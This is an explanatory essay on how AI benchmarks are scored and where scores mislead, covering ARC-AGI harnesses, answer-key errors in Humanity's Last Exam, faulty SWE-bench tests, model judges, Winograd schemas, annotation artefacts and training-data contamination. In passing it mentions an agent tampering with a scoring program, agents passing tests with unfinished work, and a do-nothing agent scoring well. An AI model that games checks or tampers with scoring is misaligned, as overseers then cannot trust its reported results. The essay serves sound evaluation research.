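| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 probably also comes from the Provider Adapter, since the other high scores in the list do. If so, which model ranks first depends on the harness. Claude leads by 11 points when models have to keep their own notes, and GPT-6.2 leads by about two when each company manages the memory in its own way. The first ranking would matter more to a researcher studying how well models organise what they have learned, and the second to a customer choosing a product.

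### Telling the explanations apart

Both the model and the interface account for a large part of the early failures. The harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra, but it should have made little difference if the models had only lacked ability. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol could remember its reasoning, it reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, and it should have come close to 100% if the interface had been the only problem. With the Standard harness, the newer model scored 55 points higher than the older one.

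Another harness makes it harder to say what the older models lacked. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness called Schema to have models play "like physicists". The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it where they differ. Finally, it uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% with Schema.

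Zeng and colleagues reran each game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. This must have helped a little, but it can't explain a rise of 82 points. They also had access to the public games while developing the harness, so scores on unseen games might be lower. Still, Schema contains no strategy for any particular game. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently carry out every step of the method but failed to adopt such a method without being told.

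Whether this counts as a missing ability depends on what the test is for. A pupil who solves geometry problems only after the teacher says "draw a diagram first" knows a lot of geometry, but will do badly alone. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the teacher's advice would count as prior knowledge. Someone who only wants the problems solved can give the advice every time.

Astra needed less advice. With the Standard harness, it developed its own shorthand in the notes it carried forward. In one game, "retract10 to2" meant changing one of the coloured mechanisms as part of a planned sequence. When ARC Prize tested it with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for guards on patrol, and used a fourth to compare its predictions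 with what happened. This is close to the approach set out in Schema's instructions for older models. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

Lack of practice is the hardest explanation to test, because companies rarely disclose what they train on, but small systems offer some indirect evidence. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that started with no knowledge. It trained for an hour and a half on about a thousand grid puzzles, including the example grids of the test puzzles but not their answers. It then solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, more than many large language models. Those models had trained on far more text and knew far more about the world, so at least part of what they lacked was practice with coloured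 grids.

The same network solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, so a little practice helped little on the harder puzzles. More recent small systems have done better. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was also trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their system searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time for each. None of these systems could hold a conversation or book a train ticket. We can therefore infer as little about general ability from a pass on an easy puzzle as from a failure, unless we also know how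 the system passed.

If a model has only practised one kind of task, its skill should not carry over to others. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. What Inkling 2 Small had learned about grid puzzles helped it little in ARC-AGI-3's games. But the list does not state the harness for each score, so part of this difference may again come from memory.

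The evidence on whether Astra benefited from practice is mixed. The semi-private games were new to it, but the format and 25 sample games had been public since March, and OpenAI could have trained it on similar games. The foundation already suspected that companies had done this with the grid puzzles. But OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. That suggests a more general skill at games, though a sequel full of written explanations is more familiar than a grid without words.

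It is difficult to rule out both of the other explanations at once. Nobody has practised for a new benchmark, but the settings that suit the models are also still unknown, which is partly why scores were low in March 2026. Six months later the settings were right, but developers had had time to prepare. The best evidence of a missing ability would be failure on the first attempt at a new kind of task, with the memory and tools the model normally has. Testers can now come closer to this than they could in March, because they already have a harness with the companies' own settings ready for the next benchmark.

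### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In September, it added that the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have fixed goals and deterministic rules (the same move in the same situation always has the same effect).

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, should come out in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will target an "invention gap" by requiring new ideas, whereas the earlier versions could be solved by working out and applying rules that someone else had made. In September the foundation was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

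With earlier versions of ARC-AGI, the foundation could test members of the public, see some of them succeed and conclude that the tasks required nothing unusual. But many people never have an important new idea, and few could produce one in a twenty-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions of that kind, a model that fails will have failed at something most people can't do either. To still be able to conclude that the tasks require nothing unusual, the designers will have to find small inventions that ordinary people make easily.

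## What automatic scoring gains and loses

The ARC-AGI puzzles, the GAIA questions and the unsolved mathematics problems have little in common, but a program scores all of them. A person who spent ten minutes on each answer would need more than 400 hours to mark one model's answers to the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside say that academics need ethics approval to use human graders, and that obstacles like this can keep researchers from adopting a benchmark. They also think that designers who rely on people to judge performance don't have a well-formed idea of what performance is. This goes too far, since an editor may reliably recognise a good short story without being able to write down a rule for it.

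Without such a rule, a program has to use something simpler, and it will make mistakes, either accepting a wrong answer (a false pass) or rejecting a right one (a false fail). How often each error occurs depends largely on the scoring method.

### Scoring methods, from cheapest to most expensive

Multiple choice costs almost nothing to score, because the program only compares one letter with another. The typical false pass is a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 out of 100 questions with four options each, and guesses blindly on the other 80. It will get about 20 of those right too, so it scores 40%. To work backwards from a score, let *k* be the share of questions the model knows:

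score = k + (1 − k) / 4

k = (score − 1/4) / (3/4)

Corrected for guessing on four-option questions, a raw score of 40% implies that a model knows 20% of the answers. On GPQA's science questions, the same correction lowers the score of people outside the field from 34% to 12%, and that of specialists from 65% to 53%. The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options, but never more, will score about 50% and be wrongly credited with knowing a third of the answers. Scoring programs mark right answers wrong less often than they credit lucky guesses, mostly when a model picks the right option but writes it in a form the program can't read.

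If the test-taker has to supply a short answer, blind guesses rarely succeed, but correct answers are more often marked wrong. The model may write "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", or add a few words. Designers can prescribe a format, as GAIA does, but the harness may contradict it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found this in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark required agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find it, while the harness required them to return an answer and set a separate marker. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the program scored it as an answer. A more lenient program can accept any response that contains the right string, but then "it is not 90" passes when the answer is 90, and so does a list of every number from 1 to 100.

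Very different programs can do the same job, so code can't be scored by comparing it with a stored answer. The scorer runs the code instead. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before a human developer fixed it. Its changes have to pass tests that fail on the old code and tests that check that everything else still works. A false pass happens when the tests miss a case. For example, the function relu turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If the tests use only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. A false fail happens when a test requires a detail that a correct solution doesn't need.

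Other benchmarks check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. Ivan Bercovich, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, describes an elaborate example in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026). The agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. Bercovich's program searched the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 system files, compared a screenshot with pictures of the login screen, and looked for an image that exists only if the installer has created the right user account.

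A state check can pass an agent that did nothing if the correct final state is the same as the initial one. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned nothing at all succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. State checks can also fail an agent that reaches an equally good state that the designer didn't think of. And they usually treat all failures alike. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a web agent that leaks the user's credit card details gets the same zero as one that gives up.

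A model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can treat "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge. The prompt instructs o3-mini to compare the final answer with the answer key, without solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. This is much easier than grading an essay, but Scale AI still warns that another judge model or prompt could change the grade in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number has to be. Judges without an answer key are more likely to pass a fluent wrong answer or fail an unusual right one.

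Human experts are the most expensive graders and can assess nearly anything, but they often disagree. A benchmark that uses them needs several graders per answer, or at least an estimate of how often they disagree.

### How much these errors change scores

To find such errors systematically, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It distinguishes two conditions for a meaningful score. *Task validity* means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. τ-bench violates this condition when the do-nothing agent succeeds without knowing any rules about tickets. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success if and only if the system completed the task. Incomplete tests violate this condition when they pass a wrong program.

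The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The table gives some findings, including several that a commenter quoted in the forum thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
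| τ-bench (customer service) | An agent can list every possible answer | 40% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random inputs miss special cases | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (errands on websites) | Faulty text matching and an unchecked model judge | Up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Websites changed, so the scorer looked in the wrong place | 28% too low on browser tasks |

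Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. Some of these figures, though, don't show how much ordinary agents gained. The 38% on τ-bench, for instance, is the score an agent could get by doing nothing, and an agent that tries to help the customer won't benefit in the same way.

### Hard to find, easy to check

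Cheap scoring relies on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as proof of work and the search for a Hadamard matrix. In both, a calculation checks the answer, so nobody has to know it beforehand.

Most exam questions can be scored automatically only because the designers have done the hard part of the checking in advance. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A program can check the answer instantly because a specialist has already put the number in the key. Without the key, someone would have to find the right anatomy paper or dissect a hummingbird. Any mistake in the key affects every score.

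Some work can't be scored with a calculation or an answer key. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of software documentation. No simple test can show whether a page of instructions is clear. Terminal-Bench reviewers reject tasks such as "make this game more fun" for the same reason. A company's long-term strategy is harder still to score, since even an expert may have to wait years to see whether it was any good.

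Benchmark designers prefer work that a program can check, so benchmarks overall tend to measure that kind of work. Developers also train models with rewards that a program calculates. METR therefore suspects that models are better at automatically checkable work than at other work. If so, scores on these benchmarks will make models look more useful than they are.

### Wrong answers in the key of Humanity's Last Exam

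In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tested them on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed errors in the answer key. It then used AI and human reviewers to check the answers against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required them to check the answer fully.

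The organisers responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. They had recruited students from top American universities to solve 200 questions in full, used the results to remove or revise bad questions, and repeated the exercise with another 200. They then estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the estimate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result.

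The organisers have a point about single dissenters. If three reviewers each independently reject a good answer one time in ten, at least one of them will object to 27% of the good answers. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, which settled the matter. Such checks can be awkward. The forum thread on the audit contains both a claim that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand and an encyclopedia's report that snakeflies were introduced there but didn't become established. But the organisers' procedure lets question writers defend their own questions, which they have an interest in keeping. The true error rate for these subjects may well lie between the two estimates.

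Even the lowest figure matters now that models score so high. If the key is wrong on 15.4% of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly will score about 85%, so Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would be about ten points below the practical maximum, rather than 26 points below 100%. The organisers expected this and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from an Alibaba team, also provides a checked and revised version of the exam.

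### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified should have been more reliable than most benchmarks because OpenAI had already screened its problems. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the remaining problems.

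It picked the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported that 59.4% of them had serious flaws:

| Problem with the task | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% |
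| Tests check functions the description doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task with a narrow test, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name. The description doesn't mention the name, so a solution that works but gives the function another name fails before the tests start. In a task with a wide test, the original developer had fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

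OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and models fail more often when the tests are faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If these were the only flawed problems and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model remembered details from its training.

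OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. This time the flaws included tests that check too little, so some incorrect solutions may have passed, in addition to some correct ones being rejected.

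Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects. The developers had written the tests to check one particular change, which they had discussed at length with their colleagues, and didn't need them to recognise every other possible solution. Results can also vary between computers. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems it has been able to validate on its own equipment, so its scores may not be exactly comparable with those of a laboratory that uses all 500.

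### Tests that accept unfinished work

A program can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

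Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for a typical task. The model had done useful work, but its score of 38% makes it look as though it had finished more than a third of the tasks. The sample was small, though, and METR's staff had not worked on the projects themselves.

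*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) addressed these weaknesses seven months later. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these 47, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

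After this correction, about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests still weren't good enough to merge. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their solutions than when the automatic scorer did. Some solutions didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar automatic scores, passing the tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, even though GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality.

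The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a human developer usually gets comments and can try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections, but the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller today.

METR's maintainers also looked at a few solutions that had failed the tests, and found a good one for only one of 27 problems. Several things could explain why this seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct code. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR asked the maintainers whether they would merge the code, which is a stricter standard than whether it works. And the two faulty tasks OpenAI describes come from projects METR didn't cover.

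### How far to trust a model judge

A language model may seem a good compromise if a program misses bad documentation and human scorers cost too much. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how well AI agrees with experts, although the AI judged the tasks rather than a system's answers. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and studied earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

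The AI-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken and the engineers 249. Where the AI-assisted review had named a type of flaw, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little. This was the flaw the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Since a researcher made the final decisions in that review, agents working alone might have done worse. A grader needs to notice both errors and omissions, and agents may find omissions harder to notice.

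A judge can also be too strict. In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Bercovich mentions one that marked a task's instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person is less than three metres tall. When a judge has to choose between two answers, it may favour the longer one, the first one or the one its own model wrote. Testers can correct for order by showing each pair in both orders, but a preference for a certain style is harder to remove and can change which company's model ranks first.

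Zhu and colleagues note that the accuracy of model judges varies by subject, and recommend measuring it in a pilot study for each benchmark. The percentage of answers on which the judge and experts agree isn't enough, because if experts reject 90% of the answers, a judge that rejects everything will agree with them 90% of the time. The rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench allow a model judge only in rare cases, and only if its developer can show that it almost never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always reach the same verdict. But models trained on similar text may share the same mistake, so their verdicts still need to be compared with those of experts.

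### Rules from Terminal-Bench reviewers

Bercovich's two guides draw on experience with hundreds of tasks rather than on experiments, but their main rules would have prevented most of the faults OpenAI found. Tests should check the outcome, not the method. A task shouldn't require the agent to edit a file with a particular program if another would do, unless the requirement is there to prevent cheating. Tests also shouldn't check for a software library that the instructions didn't ask for.

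In one task, the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain actions. Some tests checked whether the right people could perform them, which is what the user cares about. Others checked the permission settings directly, and might have rejected different settings that had the same effect.

The instructions also have to state everything that the tests require. Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each write a scoring program from the instructions alone. If the instructions are complete, any solution that passes one program will pass the other. The diagram task in SWE-bench Verified fails this check because no expert would guess that the function must be called `get_annotation`.

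If agents keep failing a task, its author can temporarily add hints or name the method to use. If an agent then succeeds, the tests accept at least one solution besides the author's. But if adding one missing fact makes a very hard task very easy, the task was mostly testing whether the agent could guess that fact. Another warning sign is several agents giving the same answer and being marked wrong, because that answer may be correct.

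Some tasks are hard to score fairly even with these rules. Bercovich trained word2vec, a program that represents words as lists of numbers, 25 times. A well-known check is to subtract the numbers for "woman" from those for "queen", add those for "man" and see whether the nearest word is "king". "King" always appeared in the list of nearest words, but its rank varied from 1 to 40. A test that requires a rank in the top ten would fail some properly trained models, while one that accepts any rank in the top 40 might pass a badly trained model.

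### Cheap to score, expensive to run

Automatic scoring makes only the scoring of a benchmark cheap. Writing a good task can still take a long time, and Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took their author and reviewer well over forty hours combined. Running the systems being tested also costs money, particularly for agents, which may read and write hundreds of thousands of words and symbols for a single task.

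For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA and a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, but costs varied widely. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, cost more than $450. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

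Spending more didn't reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason for longer didn't improve its score. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would leave this out, so Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost.

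Running time can exclude a task even if a program can score it well. Bercovich's Windows XP task had one of the most thorough automatic checks in Terminal-Bench, but it never made it into the official set because it took too long to run. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and agents had two hours to finish.

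## Shortcuts and leaked answers

A scoring program checks only the answer, not how the system found it. A system may therefore score well without using the ability being tested. It may have taken a shortcut, such as picking up a clue in the wording, or its training data may have contained the question and the answer, which researchers call contamination. Unlike an agent that tampers with the scoring program, such a system gives the right answer, so more accurate scoring doesn't help.

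### The Winograd schemas

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed an alternative to the Turing test that was supposed to leave no room for shortcuts. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) set out the details. In the best-known question, the system reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

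In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", people see at once that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it.

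A schema has to meet these conditions:

- The sentence mentions two parties of the same sort and contains a pronoun that could refer to either.
- Replacing one word or short phrase changes the answer.
- An untrained adult ("your Aunt Edna, say") finds the answer obvious.
- Nobody can find the answer by ignoring the rest of the sentence. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant fails this condition, since pills can't be pregnant.
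- Word statistics don't give the answer away. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can simply rely on how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together. Levesque and colleagues suggested a delivery truck instead.

The main protection against shortcuts is the replaced word, which changes the correct answer. The test uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the party mentioned first will be right half the time, the same as if it had guessed. Levesque and colleagues therefore thought the test was "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would help little unless someone had posted the answers online.

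Winograd schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour. Many promising sentences had no usable counterpart. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" is Bill, but changing "jealous" to "pleased" means "he" could be either man. The standard collection has only 273 sentences.

The only contest took place in July 2016, at a large AI conference, with a prize of $25,000. Because schemas were scarce, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from published texts. In one, from a children's book, a donkey wished that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". To win, a system had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within 5% of human performance.

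The organisers tested the material on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). The organisers then selected problems on which people agreed very reliably. In the competition, four teams entered six systems, and the best got 58% right (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*). The same system had scored 48% before a correction for unexpected punctuation in the input files. No system qualified for the second round, so none faced the actual schemas in competition.

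Three years later, AI systems beat the test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a system by Vid Kocijan and others scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences in May 2019, and that another team reached 90.1% in November. Both used large language models trained first on huge amounts of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun problems.

Some of the schemas broke the rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. But a system that solved all 37 and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%, so these flaws explain little of the 90% score. Levesque and his colleagues had mainly guarded against simple statistics, such as how often two words occur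 together. Language models learn much more complicated patterns, which can depend on every word in a sentence.

Several people had predicted this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" rather than understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

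Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as planned, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines would have to as well. They now doubted that any large set of small questions of a single type could test common sense, because developers can always collect similar questions and train on them. They suggested longer tasks with free-form answers, even though these are harder to score. They had earlier decided not to ask systems to explain their answers, because nobody knew how to score the explanations.

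The 2019 systems had trained specifically for this kind of problem, so a high score was little evidence of what else they could do. It may have been better evidence for GPT-3, which scored 88.3% in 2020 without such training. Today's leading models also answer nearly all of the elementary questions that researchers have collected to expose their weaknesses. So the language models that beat the Winograd schemas did lead to much broader abilities, although the schemas alone couldn't have shown this.

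### Clues left by the question writers

The people who write a test can introduce shortcuts without noticing. SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs, test whether a system can tell how the truth of one sentence affects the truth of another. To create them, researchers showed paid online workers a sentence and asked for three more: one definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", for example, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false.

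To answer such a question properly, a system has to compare the two sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program that was given only the second sentence. It should have done no better than always choosing the most common answer, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

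The workers' habits left patterns in the sentences that researchers call annotation artefacts. To write a false sentence quickly, many workers used "nobody", "no" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. This made these sentences longer, and they accounted for half of all sentences with at least twelve words, counting punctuation marks as words. Some of the habits probably came from the instructions, which used the sentence about animals outdoors as their example of a true sentence.

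Gururangan and colleagues then tested three of the best systems of the time, which saw both sentences. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions that the simple program had got right and 72.7% on the rest. It must have relied partly on the clues, but not on them alone, since 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give.

Deleting the easy questions doesn't solve the problem. If a designer removes every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence belongs to one of the other two types. Gururangan and colleagues thought it better to balance such words across the answers. Designers can also use their experiment as an easy check on any benchmark, by hiding the part of the question that should be necessary and seeing whether the score falls to the level of guessing.

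### Adversarial filtering

Designers can also use a program to look for clues and remove them. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this method, adversarial filtering, with 113,000 questions that ask what happens next in a described scene. HellaSwag, its successor, asks the same kind of question about captions of videos and passages from how-to articles. Each question has four possible endings, of which one is the real continuation and a language model has written the other three. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, produced them as follows:

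1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each scene.
2. The designers split the questions at random into two parts and train a second model, the filter, on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. They run the filter on the other part and replace the wrong endings that it spots easily with new ones.
4. They repeat the last two steps with new random splits until the filter's accuracy stops falling.
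5. People check the result, and the designers replace any wrong ending that a person finds realistic.

The last step matters because an ending that the filter misclassifies may be a good ending. Before this check, people were right on only 60% of the video questions, and several rounds of replacing endings raised this to 94%. On the finished benchmark, the majority vote of five workers scored 95.6%, while the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. BERT-Large had also served as the filter, so the filtered questions were at least as hard for the other models of the time.

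The method removes only the clues that the filter can find. SWAG's filters were weak, and within months BERT scored over 86% on it, close to the human 88%. When Zellers and colleagues then gave BERT only the endings, without the scene, it still scored 74.8%. It scored 60.4% even when they also scrambled the words of each ending. The language model used to build SWAG had a recognisable style that the filters had missed.

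HellaSwag used a better text generator and a better filter, but these only postpone the problem. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the how-to questions with a smaller version of BERT, a version three times as large scored 63%. They estimated that with 2019 methods, matching people on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years on a single GPU. They also expected that future models might succeed by finding new clues, and recommended building a new dataset whenever that happened.

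By 2025, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, an open model small enough to run on one powerful computer, could answer about 92% of the questions correctly. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the hidden question in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, using twelve combinations of model and scoring method. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the scene or replaced it with meaningless filler text. Without the scene, Qwen still scored about 70%, compared with 25% for guessing.

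Much of this comes from the wrong endings. Chizhov and colleagues used another AI model to examine all 10,042 questions in the public test set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible. One of them recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The old language model that produced these endings wrote badly, and a modern model can detect that. HellaSwag's design made this likely, because it required wrong endings that people would find ridiculous. A model can reject an ending without the scene if the ending would be ridiculous in any scene. Some models may also have memorised the questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, since BERT did well without the scenes on SWAG when that test was brand new.

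### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which contains many benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions get into the training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or teaching material that discusses the questions. Developers may include similar questions in the examples they use to teach a model to follow instructions. Some may also add the test questions deliberately to raise their models' scores.

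Developers commonly delete training text that shares a long sequence of words with a benchmark, but this misses paraphrases and translations. They also have to keep removing new copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly repost new benchmarks in forums and other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access may leak indirectly, for example if a developer trains one model on the output of another that has seen it.

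Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, but they can write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without using language models.

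The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also tested the problems on people. Shown four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, and so can't have been trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

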